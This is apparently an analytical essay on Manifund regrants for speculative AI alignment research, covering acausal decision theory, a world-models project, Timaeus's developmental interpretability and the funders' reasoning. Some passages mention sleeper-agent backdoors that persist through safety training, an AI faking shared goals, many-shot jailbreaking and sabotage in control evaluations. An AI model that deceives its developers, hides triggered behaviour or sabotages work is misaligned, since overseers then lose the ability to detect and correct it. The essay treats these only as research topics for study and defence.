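Larsen gave $40,000, enough for a year in the cheap country where Ruthenis lived. He thought few people were seriously trying to solve alignment, and several of Ruthenis's posts had impressed him. He thought the project was very hard and unlikely to work, so he did not expect it to matter in the typical case, but he called it "big if true", relatively cheap and neglected. He also guessed that most grantmakers would find it hard to assess. Larsen thought it would be silly if Ruthenis couldn't move to the United States to work with others because he lacked the money. His grant didn't cover the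 move, since Ruthenis had asked for up to $200,000 to pay for that and savings.

The other supporters acknowledged that they were poorly placed to judge the project. Caleb Biddulph, who gave the first money, described himself as a fairly junior researcher with limited taste in theory. Tassilo Neubauer said he had planned to donate before the proposal existed and had not taken the time to understand it fully. A second grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, later recommended a $50,000 speculation grant to give the project more time.

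### Cooperation without contact

The acausal project received twice as much money as Ruthenis. It is about how AI systems should behave towards others that reason similarly but that they can't influence. Payor's lemma lets programs cooperate after reading each other's code, whereas the agents in the acausal project may know only that they are alike.

Suppose two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Neither copy can change the other's choice, and each gets more points by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

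Evidential decision theory asks what each action would indicate about the outcome. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability p, then:

- cooperating is worth 3p;
- defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. For two near-identical AI systems, p could easily be higher than that. The same reasoning might apply between civilisations too far apart ever to meet, if each treats its own decision to help others as evidence that similar civilisations will do the same.

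On the Manifund page for *Acausal safety*, the team argues that causal decision theory could also let others exploit an AI. The page doesn't give details, but a simple case shows how this might happen. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the AI buy at most one. The seller has already predicted the AI's choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box they expected the AI not to buy. The AI must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money, so if it treats the contents as fixed, it expects at least $1.50 for its dollar. In fact, it finds $3 only a quarter of the time, so it loses 25 cents per purchase on average and can keep making the same mistake.

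The team thinks this work is urgent. An AI that follows causal decision theory would want its successors to follow something close to it, so more intelligence might not correct the mistake. Training several AI systems against one another usually encourages such behaviour, and companies may not notice. The researchers planned to train models on games like the prisoner's dilemma and see whether the models' stated opinions about decision theory also changed. They also hoped to write better training material and persuade AI companies to use it.

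The argument is weakest where it moves from today's models to permanent decisions about the future, because a language model's opinions about decision theory could change with its next round of training. The team has a stronger case for keeping the question open until people have thought about it more carefully. But it also hopes to make models less inclined towards one particular theory, and an outsider would need to trust it not to replace one early commitment with another.

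The money was for Emery Cooper's salary and for research with Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, and Redwood Research was to house the project. Larsen thought the team included some of the clearest thinkers in the world on the subject, and several people he trusted had given positive references. But he also had serious doubts, because acausal interactions are so hard to think about that he considered zero progress somewhat likely, and he was not sure that progress would do more good than harm. Chen briefly skimmed the team's test of decision-theoretic reasoning and approved the project as the kind of philosophical work that people usually neglect. Mangla and Kidd, who gave half of the $80,000, do not seem to have published their reasons.

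Larsen added the last $10,000 in January 2026 because fewer people had donated than he had expected. At about the same time, Nguyen reported that the team had not yet used any of the money, but that having it available had helped with budgeting and made the researchers more willing to move to the same city. The team withdrew the money about five months later, roughly a year after the first grants, so Manifund's speed mattered less here than the promise of money.

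By then the team had also shifted its focus to how well language models reason about questions with no agreed answers, as in philosophy. It had built a set of test questions, was developing an AI that critiques arguments, and had drafted 10–15 introductory posts on acausal research. Nguyen called the test questions the best of their kind and said Anthropic had shown much interest in them. The tests could help with much more than decision theory, but most of the reported progress was on measuring AI systems, so the grant is weak evidence about what funding pure theory achieves.

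### How good are the reasons?

The comments on these projects contain six kinds of reason.

| Reason | PIBBSS (Kidd) | World-models (Larsen) | Acausal research (Larsen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view of the research | Can't evaluate it himself | Unlikely to work, but important if it does | Promising, but may achieve nothing or do harm |
| Trust in the people | Respects some of the leaders | Impressed by Ruthenis's posts | Very clear thinkers |
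| References | Would defer to PIBBSS's experts | None mentioned | Several, all positive |
| Insurance against other methods failing | Main argument | In the proposal, not in Larsen's comment | Not mentioned |
| Gap left by other funders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small cost | Gave only the minimum | Yes | Not mentioned |

No regrantor in the three cases claims to have checked the technical argument. Kidd admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to leave that to people who did. Larsen had formed an opinion of the chances of success, but in his comments he doesn't discuss whether compression would produce readable concepts or whether training in games would change a model's opinions. Manifund allows a single regrantor who understands a proposal unusually well to fund it, but regrantors funding theory have mostly relied on someone else's understanding.

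"Big if true" is a reason to consider a project, but it doesn't help separate good bets from bad ones, because it applies to nearly every ambitious proposal in the field, including Orthogonal's plan for a formal goal. If solving alignment would be worth $1 billion to a donor, a $40,000 grant breaks even when its chance of leading to a solution is 1 in 25,000. At 1 in 1,000 the grant is worth 25 times its cost, and at 1 in 100,000 the donor loses three quarters of the money on average. Nobody can tell which of these chances a project has by reading someone's posts.

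Manifund makes a related argument for the whole programme, reasoning that a few successes can show that regranting works, since a few hits provide most of the value. That may justify past spending, but it doesn't help a regrantor choose between two proposals that have not succeeded yet. Smaller predictions would help more. For example, Larsen could have asked whether Ruthenis would have a formal definition for the second problem within a year, and then used the answer to decide on another grant.

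Trust in a person is easier to test, because outsiders can see whether the person finishes what they start. Evan Hubinger gave this kind of reason for backing a researcher named Lawrence, whose project was not theory. He wrote on Manifund that independent alignment work without a mentor did not have a fantastic record, but that Lawrence had a solid one. It is sensible to weigh a general pattern against what a funder knows about one applicant, but this works less well when the project needs new skills. Hudson's ability to do the mathematics was no reason to expect that he could run the experiments, and he lost months on them.

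A theorist's good record may also measure the wrong thing. Ruthenis had won prizes in two alignment contests, and Oesterheld had published widely and, according to the proposal, invented most of the relevant concepts in his area. This is good evidence that they can produce ideas other specialists respect, but it is little help in judging whether those ideas will ever be useful for a real AI system, which is the main uncertainty about speculative theory.

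References add independent evidence only if the people giving them formed their opinions separately. Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a referee praises 90% of strong teams and 30% of weak ones. One favourable reference raises the odds that the team is strong to 3 to 1. Three independent references raise them to 27 to 1. If all three referees are repeating the same friend's opinion, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

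Larsen chose his own referees for the acausal team, which is better than using ones the applicants suggest. But few people study acausal interactions, and anyone able to judge the team has probably read its work, attended its retreats or collaborated with it. Ruthenis offered Wentworth as a reference. Wentworth was working on one of the project's three problems and had helped judge one of the contests Ruthenis won, so his praise and that prize are not fully independent evidence. A former co-author of Hudson's also endorsed his new organisation on Manifund, and advised him to try his ideas sooner on advanced models and realistic tasks. People this close to the work can give useful advice, but they are likely to share the applicant's view of what matters.

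The references for the acausal project also didn't address Larsen's main worry. They confirmed that the researchers were good, but he doubted whether even good research would be beneficial. Leaving that doubt unresolved is risky when one regrantor's support is enough to fund a project. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 14 regrantors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. Low interest from other regrantors may mean that they have overlooked a project, as Larsen apparently assumed when he gave his last $10,000, or that they share the doubt. Because the work might be harmful, he should have found out which was true before giving more. Mangla's support is some reassurance, though she later worked at the same organisation as Larsen.

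Theory that a regrantor doesn't expect to need is best justified as insurance, but it must be useful in the situation it is meant to insure against. In one of Kidd's scenarios, AI development takes longer than expected, and slow basic research has time to mature. In another, abilities jump suddenly, so the research must already be finished, and a programme that trains people for one or two years may be too late. Research is also weaker insurance when it depends on the same assumptions as everything else, which is why Kidd worried about more interpretability at PIBBSS. Ammann's reply points to the opposite risk, that theory with no contact with real systems may be useless in every scenario.

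All three comments mention a gap left by other funders. Such a gap can show that a regrantor's money makes a difference, but not that the project is good, and it may be a warning if other funders looked closely and declined. When Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he noted in his comment on Manifund's dashboard that the project had been overlooked, so there was no reason to fear that other funders had seen a flaw. The theory comments don't distinguish between overlooked and rejected projects. They mostly refer to what large funders tend to support, not to what any of them thought of the proposal.

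Low cost is a fair reason to fund a project once. In 2025 Manifund expected regrantors to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and $40,000 for a full year of research is cheap by the standards of AI safety. But it was also 40% of what Larsen gave in the cycle. Regrantors who call a project cheap should compare it with what else the same budget could fund, and none of them did so in these comments.

### Proposals that got little

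Regrantors explain the grants they make but don't have to explain why they passed over a proposal, so almost all the written reasons come from people who said yes. Readers therefore can't tell from the comments whether many rejected theorists also had clever posts, good references and a neglected idea.

Kidd asked Ruthenis what could make the world-models project fail and where else he had applied. Ruthenis answered in detail, saying that the central idea could fail or that development could take longer than the time left before advanced AI. Kidd did not give any money in that cycle and doesn't seem to have said why. Ruthenis got one regrant and about a fifth of the maximum he had asked for. Ngo gave a smaller amount, $5,000, to the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar, and Kidd gave $2,000 to the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, though a small grant can be all that an event needs.

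Kidd explains on his regrantor page why he paid $1,500 towards a $5,500 conference on AI and nonhuman minds. About a quarter of the sessions were on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral concern, a topic he thought important and neglected, so he paid roughly that share. He opposed aligning the first very powerful AI systems with the interests of nonhumans, because he thought this would make an already dangerous period harder to manage. But in late 2025 he gave $10,000 to a project listed as "AGI alignment to nonhumans". He may have changed his mind or seen an important difference between this project and what he had opposed. Other donors could ask him about it, since he published his earlier reasoning.

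## What did the developmental interpretability grant buy?

In 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 to a small team that wanted to catch dangerous behaviour in neural networks while it was still forming. The money paid for a feasibility study that led to two main papers. It also helped the team start the research organisation Timaeus months earlier than it otherwise could have. The scientific results support a narrower idea than the team's original one. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a non-profit with a $160 million grant, and Manifund now claims that this early funding alone repaid its whole regranting budget, though that claim depends on generous assumptions.

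### Singular learning theory

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Very different weights can give the same loss. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, studies how much the weights can vary around each good setting without raising the loss much, and how this affects what a network learns.

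Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss function is either w² or w⁴. Both are lowest at w = 0. If any loss up to 0.0001 is acceptable, w can be up to 0.01 away from zero under w², and ten times as far, up to 0.1, under w⁴.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this room shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, roughly:

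V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In a textbook statistical model with d weights that each have a separate effect, it is d/2. In a neural network, many weights can change together without affecting the output, so the coefficient can be far below d/2 and can differ between networks of the same size. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

Researchers usually estimate a local learning coefficient around the weights that training has reached. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a later Manifund funding request, describes the coefficient as a measure of how far the weights must move before the model's behaviour changes meaningfully.

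The theory's main formula weighs accuracy against simplicity. For an ideal learner that uses Bayesian statistics, each candidate solution has a "free energy" of approximately:

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose solution A is simple, with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, and solution B is more accurate but more complicated, with a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10.

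| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 51.1 | A |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 119.1 | A |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 176.0 | B |

The learner prefers A up to about 1,120 examples and then switches to B. This is a phase transition: a little more data changes the solution, much as a small drop in temperature turns water into ice. But real training follows a single path, changing the weights slightly at each step, rather than comparing all possible solutions, so experiments had to show whether real networks go through similar transitions.

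Developmental interpretability applies this theory to networks during training, whereas most interpretability research examines finished networks. If important structures form at a few sudden moments, researchers could find those moments and study what changed. In its launch announcement, Timaeus hoped this would lead to tests that stop dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing at all. Prevention matters because a behaviour can be hard to remove later. In an experiment on "sleeper agents", Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger. Further training to remove the behaviour instead made the model respond to a more specific trigger.

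The team mainly wanted to find out whether structures form gradually throughout training, in which case there may be no particular moment to look for.

### The six-month plan

Jesse Hoogland, a former physicist, applied for the money with Daniel Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had first proposed the agenda. The team developed it at a summit in 2023 that drew about 40 people in person and 140 online. In its proposal on Manifund, the team wrote that it had theoretical and empirical reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process", although the details were unclear.

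The plan included completing an analysis of a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It also included a study of induction heads, parts of a language model that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it.

The team would then look for transitions in a wider range of models and sort the weights at each transition into control variables and state variables, terms borrowed from physics. When water freezes, temperature is a control variable because changing it causes the transition, and density is a state variable because it changes as a result. Sorting a network's weights this way would help explain a transition as well as detect it. The team would also compare the structures that formed at each transition with those in the finished network.

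A confidential assessment would cover whether the research could accelerate AI capabilities. The team thought this risk was quite low for the next year but was less confident about the longer term.

The team expected the six months to "confirm" that the agenda was viable, and its goals didn't include any result that would count as failure. It also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years, a prediction that is easier to check.

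### Who paid, and why

The project raised $144,650, almost all of it from Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger was the main funder, so the single $100,000 donation was presumably his. Kidd gave $20,000, which would leave about $23,000 from Weinberg and Abramovitch together.

Hubinger knew Hoogland from mentoring him at MATS, and Richardson considers such private knowledge an ideal basis for a regrant. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it named Hubinger as one of its two advisers. His support gave the team money and guidance, but also gave him a stake in its reputation.

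Kidd described developmental interpretability as promising and underexplored. He hoped it would help predict and steer dangerous tendencies in an AI, such as pretending to share its developers' goals. Hoogland had impressed Kidd at MATS, where he responded well to criticism, and Murfet had impressed Kidd at a conference in Australia. Kidd also counted endorsements from Hubinger, the researcher David Krueger and Murfet in Hoogland's favour, though Murfet was hardly a neutral referee because he had proposed the agenda himself.

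Two of Kidd's reasons for the grant would have applied even if the theory turned out to be wrong. He had met many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in, and he thought this research would suit them. He also wanted Australia to have a dedicated AI safety organisation, because the country had produced many good researchers but had nowhere for them to work.

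Kidd acknowledged that he didn't entirely understand the research, even after reading several posts and watching several talks. He could have spent more time on it, but felt confident enough to recommend $20,000. He also worried that Hoogland was young to run a research organisation, that Murfet was new to AI safety, and that the University of Melbourne might not be supportive.

Hoogland had told Kidd that one paper cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, so Kidd paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund the other half. Hoogland and Murfet needed more money within a week to hire another assistant. The grant took 40% of Kidd's $50,000 budget, a large share for an agenda he only partly understood.

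### What the team delivered

The results below come mainly from the progress reports in Hoogland (2026).

| Promised in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|
| Study of the toy model of superposition | Paper in 2023 |
| Study of induction heads | Paper in 2024 |
| Search for transitions in other models | Sharp transitions in simple models, smoother stages in larger ones |
| Sorting weights into control and state variables | Unfinished |
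| Examining structures at each transition | Partly finished |
| Confidential risk assessment | No public result |

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* examined how ordinary training differs from ideal Bayesian learning. The team concluded that phase transitions occur in the toy model and in another simple kind of network, and that its tools could detect them.

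The induction-head paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, studied more realistic language models and found that they develop in stages. In some stages the loss changed only slightly while the local learning coefficient fell substantially, as the model began to compute its answers differently. Someone monitoring only the loss could easily have missed these changes. This finding is the best early evidence that the coefficient adds something to existing measurements.

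The same research weakened the original idea, because larger models did not go through the same sharp transitions. The team argued that its theory still applied to the larger models' stages. That may be right, but a gradual stage has no obvious beginning, so it is harder to tell when a dangerous structure starts to form. Richardson concluded that the study had shown the agenda to be worth pursuing and had validated the importance of phase transitions, though the conclusion about phase transitions has weaker support.

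In 2024 Hoogland wrote that the team would sort the weights into control and state variables "in the next few months". He later copied that sentence into his final report on the grant, and he didn't mention the sorting again in his reports on the follow-up project. It is one missing item out of six, but an important one, because it was the part of the plan most likely to explain what causes a transition.

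Hoogland called the project a major success, but said that understanding neural networks was not enough and that the research now had to connect directly to alignment. At his price of $40,000 a paper, $143,200 would pay for three or four. By mid-2024 the team listed four main papers by its members and collaborators, but by then it had also received several times as much money from other funders. The regrant paid for a respectable part of that research, but it's impossible to say exactly which part.

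### The 2024 follow-up

Timaeus returned to Manifund in 2024 to ask for $670,000 over eight months. About half would pay researchers and research assistants, and $55,000 would pay for computing. The project eventually received $80,680, or 12% of the request, nearly all from two donations of $50,000 and $30,000.

The new work relied on restricted versions of the local learning coefficient, which change only some of the weights or use only one kind of data. This lets researchers test, for example, whether one part of a network is especially important for computer code. In a language model with three million weights, the team found that some induction heads were partly specialised in code.

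Timaeus proposed four projects, and Hoogland reported on all of them when he closed the grant in August 2026.

| Project | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding-based evaluation | Test how a model reaches its answers, as well as whether they are right | Not published; some ideas went into a later paper on measuring complexity |
| Backdoor detection | Find hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | No detector; somebody else succeeded with a closely related method |
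| Simplicity bias and deception | Explain why safety training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | A position paper, and continuing work on biases in reward models |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Explain how very long prompts can defeat a model's safety training | Not done; the team studied related questions |

The evaluation project came closest to a practical safety tool. A model can do well on a test because it has memorised the answers or because it has learned to solve the problems, and it may be impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Timaeus hoped to distinguish the two using the learning coefficient. It worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. Hoogland promised a final update that April but didn't post one until August 2026. By then other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas,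 which reduced the value of publishing the work.

Timaeus received an eighth of the money it had requested, so it could not reasonably have completed everything. Hoogland also acknowledged that its priorities had changed as the research progressed, which is normal. But the team had expected new alignment techniques by mid-2025. The closest result in his report is *Patterning*, a paper on correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it in mid-2026.

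### Doubts about the agenda

When it launched, Timaeus published the strongest criticism it knew of, which was that although phase transitions occur in neural networks, nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. Its answer was to begin with small systems, where it could prove that transitions existed, and work up to larger ones. It also warned that simple measurements might miss a real transition. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a failure to find transitions can always be blamed on the measurements.

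In a comment on the 2024 request, Adam Gleave raised the broader concern that other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little about how real ones behave. His example was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's training with a much simpler mathematical system. He said he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether it would do better, and asked readers not to defer to him on the research.

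Gleave supported Timaeus anyway and, as with Kidd, his reasons were mainly about the people. Timaeus had quickly built a strong team, and he expected the team to recognise a dead end and move on. He disclosed that he was an informal adviser and that Hoogland worked in an office run by Gleave's organisation, which might earn a little if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen accepted this and approved the grant.

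The team answers this kind of scepticism from experience, saying that the learning coefficient often reveals information that the loss and other measurements do not. The induction-head results support that claim for small models. By early 2025, Hoogland reported that the team had solved the engineering problems of estimating the coefficient in models with billions of weights.

Scaling up doesn't remove every difficulty, because the estimates also depend on technical settings. Timaeus said that each increase in size required researchers to work out good settings and check the results again. That is acceptable in research but would be a weakness in a safety test, because a company that wanted to pass could choose settings that gave a reassuring number.

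Outside interest is some evidence that the agenda is useful. Gleave reported that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, another research group, had taken up similar work. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the area, though the category is wider than Timaeus's methods. The independent backdoor detector is stronger evidence than either, because someone outside the project used a related technique to solve a practical problem. None of this shows that the methods can detect an AI that is deliberately hiding its goals, which is a much harder test.

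### From Timaeus to Resolution

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Timaeus | $144,650 | Manifund regrantors and small donors |
| 2023 | Timaeus | $29,400 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed |
| 2023 | Timaeus | $426,000 | Jaan Tallinn, through the SFF |
| 2024–25 | Timaeus | $80,680 | Donors on Manifund |
| 2025 | Timaeus | $1.5 million and $2 million | Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund |
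| 2026 | Resolution | $160 million | Coefficient Giving |

Timaeus also received money from the LTFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and AISI. In the same 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $20,000 for the organisers of the summit where the agenda took shape. Lightspeed's $50,900 award to "Carroll" probably went to Liam Carroll, an independent researcher at the time and a co-author of the induction-head paper. If so, Lightspeed put more money into the agenda through him than through Timaeus.

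The funder's records support part of the 2025 figure. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz funds the recommendations of Coefficient Giving, which was then called Open Philanthropy. The total matches the $1.5 million in Manifund's account, but Manifund is the only source for the other $2 million.

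Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), calling it the largest AI safety grant it had ever made. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

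Resolution, originally called Sequent, began in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving. Manifund estimates that about half of its founding team came from Timaeus and half from AISI. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory and combine this with careful experiments, a much wider programme than developmental interpretability. Coefficient Giving mentioned Irving but not Timaeus when it announced the grant.

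### The 53-fold return

Manifund treats the 2023 regrant as if it had been an investment in a start-up. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including the SFF and Lightspeed money.
2. Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore now be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its entire regranting budget so far.

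Manifund explicitly assumes that all donations in a year form one funding round and that the organisation sells the same share of itself every year. The calculation leaves out how these yearly sales would dilute earlier investors, who own a smaller fraction of a start-up each time it sells new shares. If Timaeus sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, an investor from 2023 would keep 80% of the original stake after the first sale, 64% after the second and 51.2% after the third.

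Let G be the size of the 2026 grant, c the share credited to Timaeus and s the share sold each year. The regrantors' stake is then worth:

(143,000 ÷ 599,700) × G × c × (1 − s)³

With Manifund's own figures and s at 20%, the stake is worth about $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. It covers the budget only if Timaeus sold no more than about 12% of itself each year.

The 20% credit is also a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because half of the founders came from Timaeus, but the grant may have depended much more on Irving than on the number of people from each organisation. The estimate also depends on whether to count the $52 million that Resolution has not yet secured.

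| Credit to Timaeus | $160 million, no dilution | $160 million, 20% sold each year | $108 million, 20% sold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million | $2.6 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million | $6.6 million |

With 50% credit, the stake still repays the budget in every column. With 20% credit, it does so only if there is no dilution and Resolution gets the whole grant. The merger accounts for most of the result. If the calculation stopped in 2025, and Timaeus did receive $3.5 million that year, the stake would be worth about $530,000 after two sales of 20%. That would be a very good return, almost four times the original grant, but far too little to pay for the programme.

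Manifund also picked out Timaeus as a success after the fact. One success that large could justify past spending by itself, but Manifund also uses the figure to raise money for 2026, and new donors can learn little from it about how often regrantors find such a project.

The comparison with a start-up has a more basic flaw. Investors pay more for a company when they expect it to earn more, so a high price is some evidence of value. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution has mostly yet to do, and if that research fails, the money will have reduced no risk. By Manifund's method, an organisation that could do the same work for $16 million would have been a tenth as good an investment.

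The difference the early money made would be a better measure. Hoogland told Richardson that the money let the team start months sooner, and that he was "pretty sure" public backing had helped with later fundraising. Manifund thinks the comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped persuade the SFF. But the team had already applied to Lightspeed and the SFF when it posted its proposal, and Richardson thought the team would probably have received other funding anyway.

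Timaeus had about $800,000 for the 15 months from October 2023 to the end of 2024, or roughly $53,000 a month. If the regrant let Timaeus start three months earlier, and its work was worth what it cost, the extra months were worth about $160,000, slightly more than the regrant. The benefit would be much larger if everything that followed, including Resolution, also happened three months earlier. Manifund has this larger benefit in mind when it argues that even three months could matter during a race to automate AI research. But Resolution's founders say they launched when they did partly because AI systems had only recently become good enough to help with theory, and an earlier start for Timaeus would not have changed that.

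## Had larger funders really passed on these projects?

There seems to be no public record of a larger funder refusing any of the eight main theory projects that Lightspeed and Manifund's regrantors supported. Seven of the eight also got money from the LTFF or the SFF, and Open Philanthropy directly funded two of them, PIBBSS and Timaeus. Regrantors had good reason to think that large funders were wary of basic theory, since Open Philanthropy told applicants so in 2025, but that wariness doesn't show that a funder turned down any particular proposal.

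### What "passed on" could mean

The best evidence that a funder refused an application would be a statement from the applicant or the funder. Manifund, for example, publicly acknowledged that Lightspeed had turned down its pitch. None of the eight theory projects appears to have made a rejection public.

A funder may also never have received an application. Checking this requires knowing where the project applied, which regrantors usually don't mention in their comments. Thomas Larsen came closer than most in his 2023 notes for the LTFF on Joseph Bloom, who studied the inner workings of AI models. Larsen expected that without the grant Bloom would look for money elsewhere and, if that failed, seek an engineering job at a safety organisation. This prediction doesn't show what other funders had already done.

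To judge whether a funder was too slow, we need to know when the project applied, when it needed the money and when the funder decided. Timaeus is the only one of the eight projects with most of these dates on record. It had already applied to Lightspeed and the SFF when it needed money within a week to hire an assistant. Manifund's regrantors paid in August 2023, and the larger SFF grant followed in the autumn.

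The easiest case to prove is that a larger funder paid at the same time or later, because funders publish dated lists of their grants. Those lists are nearly useless for finding refusals. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 LTFF grants over 16 months and an acceptance rate of 37.4%, which implies roughly 550 rejected applications, but they named none of the rejected applicants. They also listed many recipients as "Anonymous", including one who got $14,019 for work that covered agent foundations. A theorist missing from the LTFF's list may therefore have been refused, may never have applied, or may have received a grant anonymously.

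A zero in the SFF's 2023 table is just as ambiguous. The SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed did and aimed for a total for each applicant, so its evaluators may have given ALTER nothing because they thought Lightspeed had already given enough. Or ALTER may have applied only to Lightspeed.

### The eight projects

The table covers money from outside Lightspeed and Manifund. "Not known" means there is no public record of a grant or a refusal. The amounts for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) come from its 2023 announcement and its later list of grants. For 2025 and 2026, they leave out extra sums that the SFF marks separately.

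| Project | LTFF | SFF | Open Philanthropy | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $30,000 to Leake (2023) | $275,000 speculation grant (2023) | Not known | LTFF paid earlier, SFF at about the same time |
| ALTER | $100,000 to Kosoy (2023) | $60,000 (2025) | Not known | LTFF paid earlier, SFF later |
| Payor | Not known | $202,000 (2025), $207,000 (2026) | Not known | SFF paid later |
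| ACS | Not known | $12,000 (2023), $400,000 (2025), $1,352,000 (2026) | Not known | SFF paid at the same time and later |
| PIBBSS | $180,200 (2022), $100,000 (2023) | $186,000 (2023), $82,000 (2026) | $239,000 (2023), $1,686,290 (2025) | All three paid before Kidd did |
| Timaeus | Paid, amount not known | $426,000 (2023), $513,000 (2026) | $1,557,000 (2025) | SFF was slower, Open Philanthropy paid later |
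| Acausal project | Not known | Not known | Not known | Nothing either way |
| World-models project | Paid for Ruthenis's earlier work | $50,000 speculation grant | Not known | LTFF paid earlier, SFF later |

The LTFF was smaller than Lightspeed in 2023, so only the SFF and Open Philanthropy were strictly "larger funders". But several of these theorists were already known to grantmakers through LTFF grants. The LTFF had made a similar grant to Vanessa Kosoy in late 2020, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was paying the other half of her stipend. In 2025 the SFF also recommended $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, apparently what her group became after leaving ALTER.

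PIBBSS is the weakest example of a neglected project. Open Philanthropy had given it $239,000 for a summer fellowship in March 2023, more than a year before Ryan Kidd gave it $25,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd thought his donation still mattered because large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. PIBBSS was doing better than that field-wide trend would suggest.

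The acausal project is the strongest candidate for one that larger funders overlooked, but mostly because so little is known about it. At least one funder had shown interest in the subject, since the LTFF paid $10,000 in February 2023 for a retreat on a closely related topic, "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from theorists

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in technical AI safety. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas, with stars beside the favourites and daggers beside those where proposals would face a high bar. Most speculative theory falls under two of the areas marked with a dagger. One is conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, which includes research into the nature of agency. The other is "moonshots", entirely new agendas for aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

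Open Philanthropy wrote that conceptual work had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its own staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It gave the same two reasons for caution about designing more transparent neural networks, which is largely engineering, so its caution wasn't just hostility to philosophy. It criticized moonshots for a lack of clear progress, but was willing to consider three- or six-month planning grants to help people develop an idea into a full proposal.

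Open Philanthropy was more receptive to theory about trained neural networks. It invited work on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one solution when many would fit the data. One project it suggested was close to what Timaeus did: studying how real training differs from the idealised version in singular learning theory. Applicants had to avoid assumptions that would fail in realistic conditions and check their claims against real networks. QACI would have had difficulty meeting these requirements because it depends on an AI that nobody knows how to build.

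One of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds was estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something terrible once in a billion prompts, testers would need about three billion random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A theorist could instead try to calculate the probability from the model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy preferred researchers to start with behaviour common enough to measure by sampling, so they could compare their estimates with the true rate. A funder can then find out whether a method works before anyone relies on it for events too rare to observe.

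Many of the starred topics were empirical and easier to measure. In a control evaluation, for example, a red team makes an AI attempt sabotage, while a blue team tries to get useful work out of it and catch the attempts. A grantmaker can look at how often the sabotage succeeded, but has no similar measure for a new definition of agency.

Open Philanthropy thought experiments were usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's language models. It also accepted that theory may become more necessary as AI advances, because researchers will be able to test a smaller share of the possible inputs and may have reason to distrust what the AI tells them. It therefore wanted theory to make predictions about real systems as early as possible, which is reasonable for a funder with many measurable projects to choose from.

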